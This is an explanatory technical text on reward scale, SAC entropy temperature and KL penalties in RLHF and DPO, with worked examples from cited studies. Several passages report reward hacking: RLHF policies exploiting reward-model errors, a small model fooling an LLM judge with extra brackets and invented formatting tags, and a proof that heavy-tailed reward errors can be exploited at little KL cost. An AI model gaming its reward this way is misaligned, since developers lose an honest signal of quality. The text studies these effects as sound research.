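Entropy bonuses also accumulate over time. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds a policy's value, including the bonus, at $(1 + \ln n)/(1-\gamma)$ for $n$ actions and a temperature of at most 1. With four actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 239, of which 139 is entropy. Rewards that come on every step accumulate too, so the balance between reward and entropy holds, but a single reward at the end doesn't accumulate. A final reward of 100 that takes 10 steps to reach has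 a discounted value of 90, compared with at most 13 for the entropy along the way at $\alpha = 1$. If it takes 200 steps, the reward is worth 13 and the entropy up to 120.

Designers sometimes adjust $\gamma$ for this kind of reason. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) describes an underwater robot that uses SAC to learn to follow a pipeline. The robot's designers lowered $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.95 to shorten the planning horizon relative to the bonus for completing the route.

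### Entropy as reward, or only in the policy update

SAC uses entropy in two places. The actor maximizes the critic's estimate plus $\alpha$ times the entropy in the current state. The critic learns from targets that include the entropy of later states:

$$r + \gamma\big[Q(s',a') - \alpha \ln \pi(a'|s')\big].$$

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, call the first use an entropy cost and the second an entropy reward. The entropy cost only keeps the policy from becoming too deterministic in the current state. The entropy reward also makes the agent seek out states where it will act randomly. Several other algorithms, such as A3C, use only the entropy cost.

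In tasks that can end early, the agent collects the entropy reward on every step until the episode ends and then receives nothing. The entropy reward therefore works like a constant added to every reward, and adding a constant can change which policy is best in these tasks.

Yu and colleagues show this with a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end, receives a penalty of 0.05 per step, and ends the episode by reaching the right end. Its action is a number between −1 and 1, and only actions of at least 0.8 move it right. A uniform policy has an entropy of $\ln 2$, so at $\alpha = 0.2$ the bonus is about 0.14 per step. The net reward per step is then $0.14 - 0.05 = 0.09$, and the agent does best by never finishing. In the experiment, SAC with this fixed temperature made hardly any progress. Multiplying the rewards by 3 would have made each step a net loss again, because the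 penalty would rise to 0.15 while the bonus stayed at 0.14.

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. SACLite drops the entropy reward and keeps the entropy cost. SACZero keeps the entropy reward but subtracts its moving average, so that it averages about zero. Both learned the chain task well at the fixed temperature. The offset no longer mattered when the researchers stopped the episode from ending early, so that the agent could stay at the right end for the rest of the 50 steps. With an adjustable temperature, all three methods learned to spend 47 steps there, the best possible result.

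A less artificial example used a simulated two-legged robot, which earned up to 300 points for walking to a distant goal and lost 100 if it fell. Under ordinary SAC, with a temperature that started at 1 and adjusted itself, the robot learned to do the splits and stay on the ground. This avoided the fall and prolonged the episode, so the robot collected more entropy reward. By about 1.2 million steps the temperature had decayed, but the robot was still unlearning the habit at 2 million. Under SACLite and SACZero, it unlearned the habit quickly.

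The offset can also be negative. For continuous actions, entropy is negative when the policy concentrates on a narrow enough range. The entropy term then penalizes each step, which favors ending the episode early. SAC's usual entropy target is negative, so the term may change from a bonus for staying alive to a penalty during training.

Across a wider set of tasks, dropping the entropy reward rarely hurt performance. On four walking and running tasks, the three methods performed about equally. On eight tasks from another benchmark, SACLite was much better than SAC on three and about the same on the rest. SAC also did much worse than SACLite on two robot-arm tasks, and an offset can't explain that gap because neither task ends early. Yu and colleagues suggest two other causes: the average entropy reward drifts as the temperature changes, so the critic has to keep relearning its values, and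 the entropy reward can distract the agent from the task. SACZero removes the drift but not the distraction. It matched SACLite at pushing a box but fell behind when the arm had to pick up an object, so both causes probably contribute.

Multiplying the rewards by $c$ still has the same effect on the target of SACLite's actor as dividing $\alpha$ by $c$, because the actor aims at a softmax of Q-values divided by $\alpha$ and those Q-values grow in proportion to $c$. However, SACLite no longer aims for the soft-optimal policy. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) analyzes learners that use different entropy weights in the actor and the critic. Measured by the soft objective, such a learner has a lasting error that depends on the mismatch and vanishes when the weights are equal. This error is a drawback only if entropy is valued for its own sake. If entropy is just an aid to learning,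 the experiments favor leaving it out of the critic or centering it. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with another algorithm. Its entropy reward is zero when the policy's entropy matches the target, but an entropy term in the actor alone generally worked well and was easier to tune.

### Automatic temperature tuning

Tuning a multiplier for every task takes a lot of work, and even a well-chosen one may stop suiting the task during training. As a policy improves, its returns grow, so the gaps between Q-values can change a great deal even when $c$ is constant. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) gives this change as its reason for not fixing the temperature.

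In a follow-up to the first SAC paper, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, had the learner set its own temperature. The user chooses a target entropy $\bar{H}$, and the learner maximizes expected return subject to the condition that the policy's average entropy is at least $\bar{H}$. The standard method for such problems attaches a price to the condition and adjusts the price until the condition holds. That price is $\alpha$, in units of reward per nat. The learner adjusts $\alpha$ by taking gradient steps that minimize

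$$J(\alpha) = \alpha\,\big(H(\pi) - \bar{H}\big).$$

The slope is the actual entropy minus the target, so $\alpha$ falls when the policy is too random and rises when it is too predictable.

In the choice between A and B, let the target be 0.325 nats, the entropy of a 90/10 policy. The best policy that meets the target picks A 90% of the time, whatever the value of $c$. The temperature that produces it is

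$$\alpha = \frac{c}{\ln 9} \approx 0.455\,c.$$

In general, multiplying the rewards by a positive constant $c$ doesn't change which policies meet the entropy target or how they rank by expected return. The same policy is therefore best for every $c$, and the temperature at the solution is proportional to $c$, which exactly cancels the change in reward size.

On the way to the solution it does not cancel. The original software starts with $\alpha = 1$ and suggests a learning rate of 0.0003, as Yu and colleagues note. Implementations usually adjust $\ln \alpha$ rather than $\alpha$, which keeps the temperature positive. They use the optimizer Adam, whose steps are about as large as the learning rate as long as the gradient keeps pointing the same way. So $\ln \alpha$ moves by roughly 0.0003 per update. Multiplying the rewards by 1,000 shifts the solution for $\ln \alpha$ by $\ln 1000 = 6.9$,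 which is about 23,000 updates' worth of movement. For the 90/10 target, the journey from $\alpha = 1$ looks like this:

| $c$ | Final $\alpha$ | Updates needed | Policy at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000455 | 25,600 | Practically a coin flip |
| 1 | 0.455 | 2,600 | A 73% of the time |
| 1,000 | 455 | 20,400 | Practically always A |

These figures assume that the policy already follows the softmax of the correct values, so real training could take longer. SAC normally makes one update per environment step, so 23,000 updates take only about 2% of a million-step run, but they come at the start, when the learner has the least data. With $c = 1{,}000$, the temperature is still 20 after 10,000 updates, so the gap between A and B is 50 times the temperature and the policy hardly ever chooses B. This does no harm if A really is better, but if the early estimates have the order wrong,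 the policy will collect almost no data on B that could correct them.

Adjusting the logarithm of $\alpha$ matters when rewards are large. If the learner adjusted $\alpha$ itself by 0.0003 per update, going from 1 to 455 would take about 1.5 million updates.

The temperature reaches the right value sooner if it starts closer to it, but the best starting value varies from task to task. When Yu and colleagues started it at 0.1 instead of 1, ordinary SAC improved on two tasks that can end early. The lower start hurt SACLite on a hard walking task and SACZero on a car-racing task, which apparently needed more exploration at the beginning.

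In tests on simulated robots, Haarnoja and colleagues found that automatic tuning worked well on every task without adjustment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the usual practice.

### Choosing the target entropy

With automatic tuning, the user chooses a target entropy instead of a temperature. The target doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, so it is easier to carry over from task to task. The usual default is minus the number of action dimensions, for example −6 for HalfCheetah.

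A policy that picks uniformly from an interval of width $w$ has entropy $\ln w$, so a target of −1 per dimension corresponds to $w = 0.37$, which is 18% of the range when actions run from −1 to 1. That percentage is arbitrary. Yu and colleagues chose the fraction first, then set targets of −0.916 per dimension for a fifth of the range and −1.609 for a tenth. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) lowers the target during training so that the policy becomes less random.

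Whether the default target works also depends on the units of the actions. Mohammadpour and colleagues give the example of a single action that ranges from −0.005 to 0.005. Even a uniform policy has an entropy of $\ln 0.01$, or −4.6 nats, so no policy can reach the target of −1, and $\alpha$ grows without limit. (The paper gives the maximum as −2, which is the base-10 logarithm.) In their experiments with actions between −0.1 and 0.1, no policy could reach the default target, the temperature became very high and learning failed. They propose setting the target a fixed fraction of the way from the entropy of a practically deterministic policy to that of a uniform one. A fraction of 0.77 gives about the same target as the default when actions range from −1 to 1.

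A fixed target also discards information that the size of the rewards might carry. With $\alpha$ fixed at 1, the agent picks the worse action 27% of the time when the two actions differ by 1 point, and almost never when they differ by 10. With a 90/10 target, it picks the worse action 10% of the time whatever the difference. If the points stand for something real, such as damage to a robot, that may be far too often. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests a more conservative target, or a separate safety layer, where mistakes are dangerous. Within one task, the policy is still more predictable in states with larger gaps between actions, because all states share one temperature and only the average entropy has to meet the target.

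Users sometimes reintroduce the dependence on reward size through other settings. The designers of the underwater robot set a target of −1.8 and also kept $\alpha$ from falling below 0.018. Because $\alpha$ is in units of reward, dividing all the rewards by 1,000 would also divide the temperature that meets the target by 1,000, and a floor of 0.018 could then keep the policy much more random than intended.

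### Constraining entropy over a whole trajectory

In SAC the critic's targets contain the temperature $\alpha$, so every change to it makes the learned values slightly out of date. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, avoid this by training two critics, one to estimate future reward and the other to estimate future entropy. The temperature is only a weight the actor uses when adding the two estimates, so changing it doesn't change either critic's targets. A reward multiplier affects the reward critic's targets but not the entropy critic's.

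They also changed what the temperature controls. Ordinary tuning compares the target with the policy's entropy in individual states, averaged over stored experience. Zhan and colleagues instead set a budget for the discounted sum of entropy from each state onward:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t H_t = \frac{\rho \bar{H}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the default target and $\rho$ is a number that the user chooses. With $\rho = 1$, a policy whose entropy equals the default target on every step uses exactly the budget. An agent can also be more random at some times and make up for it at others. Zhan and colleagues criticize ordinary tuning for demanding the same randomness in every state, which overstates the contrast, since there too only the average has to match. What is new is that the temperature now responds to the entropy the policy will produce later on.

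They added both changes to DSAC-T, a recent relative of SAC, and tested the resulting algorithm on eight simulated control tasks with five runs each. It matched or beat all the other algorithms on every task. On Ant-v3, with $\rho = 1$, its average final return was 8,640, compared with 7,086 for DSAC-T. On Humanoid-v3, with $\rho = 20$, the averages were 12,542 and 10,829.

Part of the gain on Humanoid-v3 came from the choice of $\rho$. Removing the changes one at a time gave these returns:

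| Version | Target or budget | Average final return |
|---|---|---|
| DSAC-T | $\rho = 1$ | 10,829 |
| DSAC-T | $\rho = 20$ | 11,455 |
| With separate critics | $\rho = 20$ | 11,786 |
| With separate critics and trajectory budget | $\rho = 20$ | 12,542 |

Of the 1,713-point gain, 626 points came from changing the target alone, 331 from separating the critics and 756 from the trajectory budget. The spread between runs was about 240 to 400 points, so the gain from separating the critics could be chance. Because $\bar{H}$ is negative, a larger $\rho$ means less randomness. A target of −20 nats per dimension corresponds to choosing from an interval about two billionths wide, so the best target on this task was a policy with practically no randomness. Zhan and colleagues used $\rho = 20$ for the two tasks in which the robot falls over easily and $\rho = 1$ for the other six.

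The user therefore still has to choose how random the policy should be, and the temperature still has to change from its starting value to one that suits the rewards. The actor still receives credit for future entropy, so separating the critics does not by itself remove the offset in tasks that can end early. Automatic tuning also did not replace the reward multiplier in these experiments. Zhan and colleagues list a reward scale of 0.1 among the settings shared by all the algorithms, including those that tuned their own temperature.

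## KL penalties when language models are trained on preferences

Developers of language models also trade reward against a quantity in nats, but they usually use the KL divergence from a reference policy. The model can already write fluent answers before reinforcement learning begins, and the KL penalty keeps its answers from changing too much.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026) outlines in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with higher scores. The scores only approximate what people want, and they become less reliable as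 the answers become less like those the reward model was trained on. The KL penalty is meant to limit this problem by keeping the model close to a reference policy, which is normally the language model as it was before reinforcement learning.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Treat the prompt as the state and a whole answer $y$ as one action. For a single prompt, the policy's objective is

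$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The same steps as for the entropy bonus turn this into $\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

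The rewards and the KL coefficient appear in $\pi^*$ only as the ratio $r/\beta$. Multiplying every reward by $c$ therefore has the same effect on the best policy as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. Adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to one prompt doesn't change the best policy, because the constant cancels when we divide by $Z$.

In the choice between A, which pays $c$, and B, which pays 0, suppose the reference policy picks A with probability 0.1 and $\beta = 1$:

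| $c$ | Probability of A | KL divergence from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

The last policy has moved almost as far as it can, since always picking A would give a divergence of $\ln 10 \approx 2.303$. All three policies are optimal for the same $\beta$.

Readers can therefore learn little from a published value of $\beta$ about how far a model may drift, unless the scale of the rewards is published too. If the rewards for a prompt span a range $w$, the best policy can make an answer at most $e^{w/\beta}$ times as likely as it was before training. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, that limit is $e^{40}$, or about $2 \times 10^{17}$. With rewards a tenth as large and the same $\beta$, it is $e^4$, or about 55.

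### Where a reward model's scale comes from

Nobody chooses the unit of a reward model's scores directly. It comes from the way the model is trained. Most reward models assume the Bradley–Terry model of preference, which Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write as

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_0))}}.$$

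The difference between two scores is thus the log-odds of the preference. A difference of 1 corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 4.6 to a 99% chance. Training minimizes the average of $-\ln P$ over the choices people made.

Disagreement among people's choices fixes the scale of the rewards. If people choose A over B 90% of the time, the best-fitting reward gap is $\ln 9 = 2.20$, with an average loss of 0.325. Doubling the gap raises the loss to 0.452, because the model is then too confident and incurs a large loss on the 10% of choices that went the other way. Halving the gap raises the loss to 0.398.

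Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. Comparisons with this kind of noise, at a known temperature, determine the differences between returns, while noiseless comparisons of the same outcomes determine only the order of the returns. For example, if everyone always prefers A to B, A's return must be higher, but the gap could be 1 or 1,000.

With scores in log-odds and $\beta = 1$, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by the odds with which people prefer A. In the example, the reference odds are 1 to 9 and the preference odds are 9 to 1, so the policy picks A half the time. Smaller coefficients raise the preference odds to the power $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.05$, a mild 60/40 preference multiplies the odds by $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300, so a policy can lose most of its variety under a KL penalty even when people have no strong preference. If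 two answers have the same reward and the reference policy favors one of them 10 to 1, the best policy favors it 10 to 1 at every $\beta$, so lowering $\beta$ doesn't improve the rarer answer's odds against the other.

### When nobody disagrees

If the data contain no disagreement, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best. The size of the rewards then depends on when training stops and on regularizers such as weight decay. The gradient with respect to the gap shrinks about as fast as $e^{-\text{gap}}$, so under small, constant gradient steps the gap grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Training the reward model ten times longer adds about 2.3 to the gap. If developers then train a policy on these scores, that increase multiplies the policy's odds of A by ten when $\beta = 1$ and by ten billion when $\beta = 0.1$.

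Real preferences are noisy, but the noise doesn't show in a dataset where annotators label each pair only once. A large enough network can then learn to fit every label, including those a second annotator would have reversed. Stopping training early limits this overfitting. Ackermann and colleagues trained their reward models for one pass over the data, and Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained theirs for just over one in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*.

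Graded labels solve the problem more directly. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) replaced the human annotators with a language model, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The model's labels were probabilities, such as 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for the other. Even one such label sets a finite target for the gap between the two rewards, here $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. The scale of the rewards then depends on the labeling model's confidence, which may not match how often people would disagree.

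### Accuracy and variance

Developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Accuracy doesn't depend on $c$. Dividing all of a reward model's scores by 1,000 leaves its accuracy unchanged, but training with those scores at the same $\beta$ barely changes the policy.

The variance of the rewards measures what accuracy misses. For the best policy $\pi^*$,

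$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(r),$$

so the reward gained from loosening the penalty slightly equals the variance of the reward across the policy's answers. While the policy is still close to the reference, its KL divergence is about $\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}(r)/(2\beta^2)$. In the running example the variance under the reference policy is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times c^2 = 0.09c^2$, so rewards ten times larger have a variance a hundred times larger.

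The variance depends on the policy's answers as well as on the reward model. A reward model that separates good essays from bad ones gives scores with little variance if the policy writes only good essays, or if the scores depend mainly on features that the policy's answers share. High variance doesn't prove that a reward model is good, since random scores can also vary a lot.

Two studies found that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to the result of training a policy with it. Zheng and colleagues' reward models were about as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass over the data, but reinforcement learning that started from the 200-step version gave unsatisfactory results. A smaller spread of scores is one possible cause, though they didn't test it. Lee and colleagues compared two reward models for summaries, one 77.9% accurate and the other 74.2%, and the less accurate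 one led to the better policy.

### Setting the coefficient in practice

One way to make $\beta$ comparable between reward models is to normalize the scores before they reach the policy. Zheng and colleagues' recommended method subtracts the average of past scores, divides by their standard deviation and clips the result to a fixed range. Apart from the clipping, a score then becomes

$$\frac{c\,r - c\,\bar{r}}{c\,\sigma} = \frac{r - \bar{r}}{\sigma},$$

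and $c$ has gone. The coefficient now gives the price of a nat in standard deviations. With $\beta = 0.05$, a reward model with a standard deviation of 0.5 has an effective coefficient of 0.025 on its raw scores, and one with a standard deviation of 5 has 0.25.

Normalizing also removes the link between rewards and log-odds. If scores are close together because the answers are about equally good, dividing by their small standard deviation turns slight preferences into large rewards. Some methods normalize separately for each prompt, dividing by the spread of scores among a group of answers to it.

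One can also choose a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust $\beta$. The controller raises $\beta$ when the divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below. Ziegler and colleagues used such a controller in early work on language models. In the running example, where the reference policy picks A with probability 0.1, a target of 0.511 nats corresponds to picking A half the time. Raising the odds of A from 1:9 to 1:1 requires $c/\beta = \ln 9$, so the controller settles at $\beta = 0.455c$ and the policy is the same for every $c$.

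Like automatic temperature tuning, adjusting $\beta$ to reach a fixed KL target makes only the final result independent of the reward scale $c$. If a controller can change $\beta$ by at most 2% per update, it needs about 350 updates to make up for a thousandfold change in $c$. The KL target, like a fixed entropy target, also stays the same however strong the preferences are.

Formulas can differ in ways that matter when someone copies a coefficient. Lee and colleagues' RLAIF objective is

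$$(1-\beta)\,r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

Dividing by $1-\beta$ shows that its best policy is that of an ordinary KL penalty with coefficient $\beta/(1-\beta)$. They set $\beta = 0.05$, which gives 0.053, so the difference hardly matters there. It matters more if the rewards change. If they become 20 times larger, multiplying $\beta$ by 20 gives 1, at which the reward has no weight at all. The correct value is

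$$\frac{c\beta}{1-\beta+c\beta} = \frac{1}{1.95} = 0.513.$$

### One reward per answer, a penalty for every token

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the RLAIF experiments, as in most RLHF, the model receives a score only after the last token. But the KL divergence between two models' whole answers is the expected sum of their divergences at each token.

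Suppose a model drifts by 0.05 nats per token. The total is 5 nats for a 100-token answer and 50 nats for a 1,000-token answer, so at $\beta = 0.05$ the penalties are 0.25 and 2.5. The reward doesn't grow with length unless the reward model favors long answers, so the same coefficient allows only a tenth as much drift per token in the longer answer. A value of $\beta$ that works for short summaries may be much too large for long chains of reasoning.

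The formula for $\pi^*$ already accounts for this, because it treats the answer as a whole. At $\beta = 0.05$, a reward advantage of 1 shifts the log-odds between two answers by 20 nats under $\pi^*$, whether the shift falls on one token or is spread over a thousand. If an implementation instead averages the penalty over the tokens of a 1,000-token answer, the effect is the same as dividing $\beta$ by 1,000.

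### β in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on people's choices without a separate reward model. It uses the formula for $\pi^*$ in reverse, as Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, explain. If the policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must be $\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in the difference between two answers, so the Bradley–Terry probability becomes

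$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \ln \frac{\pi(y_0)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. DPO adjusts the policy until these probabilities fit the choices.

DPO has no reward multiplier because people's choices set the scale of the reward. If people prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, DPO shifts the policy's log-odds of A by $2.20/\beta$ from the reference. If the reference policy gives A a probability of 10%, DPO raises it to 50% when $\beta = 1$ and to practically 100% when $\beta = 0.1$. RLHF would reach the same policies with a perfectly fitted reward model and the same $\beta$.

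DPO and RLHF differ when the data contain no disagreement. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the policy moves toward always picking A, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the coefficient affects only how quickly the policy moves. In RLHF, the reward model has a finite reward gap when its training stops, and that gap still limits how far the policy moves toward A.

The exchange between $c$ and $\beta$ also lets one estimate what another coefficient would have produced. Dividing $\beta$ by $\lambda$ multiplies every log-ratio between the best policy and the reference by $\lambda$, up to the constant that normalizes the probabilities. This is exact for whole answers and approximate if applied token by token. ε-DPO, the method in the 2025 paper, uses this relationship to give each pair of answers its own coefficient. During training, it estimates how strongly the policy would favor the preferred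 answer at a slightly lower and a slightly higher $\beta$. If the preference grows steadily as $\beta$ falls, it lowers $\beta$ for that pair, and if the preference shrinks steadily, it raises $\beta$. The average $\beta$ over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step. These estimates need no extra runs of the policy or the reference model, because DPO already computes both models' outputs. The resulting models did better than ones trained with ordinary DPO on general chatbot benchmarks.

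### Penalties and normalization in Secrets of RLHF

Zheng and colleagues ran one of the early public comparisons of these settings. They used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 prompts that tested helpfulness and 8,000 that tested harmlessness. In the basic version, the reward model's scores rose steadily, but neither people nor GPT-4 found that the answers improved as much. The model had learned patterns that the reward model overrated, and its answers became longer and more uniform.

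Dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation had little effect on training. Normalizing and clipping the rewards to 0.3 standard deviations kept training stable for a while, but the warning signs kept growing, suggesting that the model would collapse later. Clipping limits the reward for any one answer, but without a penalty for drift, the policy can still move any distance to obtain it.

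A KL penalty of 0.05 per nat had a lasting effect, with answers improving considerably while the model stayed very close to the original. An entropy bonus could also stabilize training, but changing one of its settings by 10% made runs fail. Smaller KL coefficients consistently led to higher scores and more drift from the original model.

They contrasted their finding with earlier work at Anthropic, which had used a coefficient of 0.001 and seen no significant effect. The two results are compatible, since a penalty 50 times weaker could easily be too weak to notice. But we can't infer much from the factor of 50 without knowing the scale of both sets of rewards.

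### Resetting the reference

A more recent experiment tested whether the ratio $r/\beta$ is all that matters in practice. Some developers reset the reference during training, so that the penalty measures the distance from a recent version of the policy. If each round reaches its optimum, then after $k$ rounds the policy is

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

This policy is also the best one for a single run with coefficient $\beta/k$, or with rewards $k$ times larger. In the running example with $c = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, one round raises the probability of A from 0.1 to 0.23, five rounds raise it to 0.94, and ten raise it to 0.9996. These probabilities match those in the table for larger values of $c$.

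Ackermann and colleagues compared the two approaches on a task of summarizing Reddit posts. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its choices, so they could measure both the score the policy was trained on and the score it was supposed to improve. They tuned $\beta$ for both methods and reset the reference every 200 steps. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a human-written reference:

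| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets did clearly better in three of the four cases. For the smaller Pythia model, the researchers also compared resets at $\beta = 0.3$ with a fixed reference at $\beta = 0.06$, which should lead to about the same policy after five rounds. After about five rounds, the scores used for training were similar, but the gold scores were much higher with resets. No fixed coefficient they tried matched the gold scores with resets. Keeping the original reference and using $\beta/i$ in round $i$, so that every round had the same optimum as with resets, worked better than a constant $\beta$ but still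 worse than resets.

The formula for $\pi^*$ correctly predicted the score that the policy was trained on, but it can't predict the gold score, because two policies with similar training scores can exploit the reward model's errors to different degrees. Ackermann and colleagues think that resets lead to flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the reward and the reward model is more accurate. In their measurements, the reward model's error on the policy's own answers and the size of the gradient both fell late in each round.

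They then tried to get the same benefit directly, by dropping the KL penalty and subtracting a multiple of the squared length of the gradient from the objective. If all rewards are $c$ times larger, the squared length of the gradient is $c^2$ times larger, so this penalty becomes stronger relative to the reward, whereas a KL penalty becomes weaker.

The table shows test accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, after training with different penalties. Either an exact rule or a small language model acting as a judge scored correctness. In both cases correctness was worth up to 2 points, and correct formatting up to 3 more:

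| Scoring | Qwen 2.5 model | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL coefficient was 0.05 throughout, carried over from the earlier experiments without tuning, so a better value might have narrowed the gap between the KL penalty and the gradient penalty. The rule and the judge can still be compared, because their rewards were on the same scale. The same KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points when a rule checked the answers, and it kept the larger one from collapsing when a judge did. Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to fool the judge by adding extra brackets and made-up formatting tags. The right coefficient therefore depends on how easily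 the policy can exploit the reward as well as on the reward's size.

### Heavy-tailed errors

All of this assumes that a large enough $\beta$ will keep the policy near the reference unless the rewards are really worth pursuing. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this assumption can fail. They write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the reward model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a high value $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. If $U$ is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with both an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

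The proof builds such a policy. It picks a threshold $t$, raises the probability of answers that score above $t$ to $k/t$, and otherwise leaves the reference policy's relative probabilities alone. The average reward then rises by about $k$ or more. With $k = 10$, the cost depends on how rare such answers were to begin with:

| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence if it was $t^{-3}$ | KL divergence if it was $e^{-t}$ |
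|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail $t^{-3}$, a policy can raise its average reward by 10 points with almost no KL divergence by giving a vastly overrated answer once in 100,000 times. With the light tail $e^{-t}$, the same strategy requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats, and any policy that gains 10 points needs at least about 7.6.

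Changing $\beta$ or using a smaller $c$ doesn't fix this, because a heavy-tailed reward is still heavy-tailed when multiplied by a positive constant. The sum $Z$ in the formula for $\pi^*$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so there is no best policy. If the true value $V$ is light-tailed, a policy with a KL divergence near zero can't have a much higher average $V$ than the reference, so the extra reward comes from errors in the reward.

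The result requires that each action lead to a definite next state and that the reward depend only on the final state. Both conditions hold when a model adds tokens to a text and receives a score for the finished text. The errors needn't be independent of the true value. The paper's positive result requires more assumptions. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, $V$ has no upper limit, and the rewards have a continuous distribution, then the average true value of the best policy grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero.

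The negative result shows that such policies exist, but its main weakness is that it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this. They think that in ordinary training the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to both become large, in which case the true value may rise too. They are more worried about controllers that hold the KL divergence at a target. With such a controller, once the reward is high, it may be easier to raise it further by overrating a few answers even more than by improving the rest.

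The reward models they tested also looked light-tailed. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two reward models, and 16,000 texts written by a chat model with one of them. The scores were mostly close to normally distributed, though one of the tests on random sequences was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that one reward model overrated. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so it can't rule out inputs that are easier to exploit. Zheng and colleagues saw long tails in the scores of their collapsed model, but the theorem is about the scores of the reference policy's answers.

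A model that can write only finitely many texts has bounded rewards, so the theorem applies only as an approximation when the highest scores are extreme. Developers can avoid the problem by limiting scores to a fixed range, but this may misrepresent goals whose true value is heavy-tailed, such as profits from trading stocks. Models can also exploit bounded scores. In the math experiment, the judge could award at most 2 points, and the larger model's accuracy still fell to 1.9% without a penalty.

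Light-tailed errors don't guarantee better answers. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that the true quality of answers eventually falls as a policy moves further from the reference, which seems to contradict the positive result for light tails. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true value are not independent in practice, since the features that earn undeserved reward may also make answers worse.

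Some developers now omit the KL penalty when a rule can check the answers. Among the 2025 reports that Ackermann and colleagues cite, those on GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 describe dropping it, while the one on Kimi K2 describes keeping it. Without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, the objective contains only rewards, so the size of the rewards can matter only through how the learner turns them into updates.

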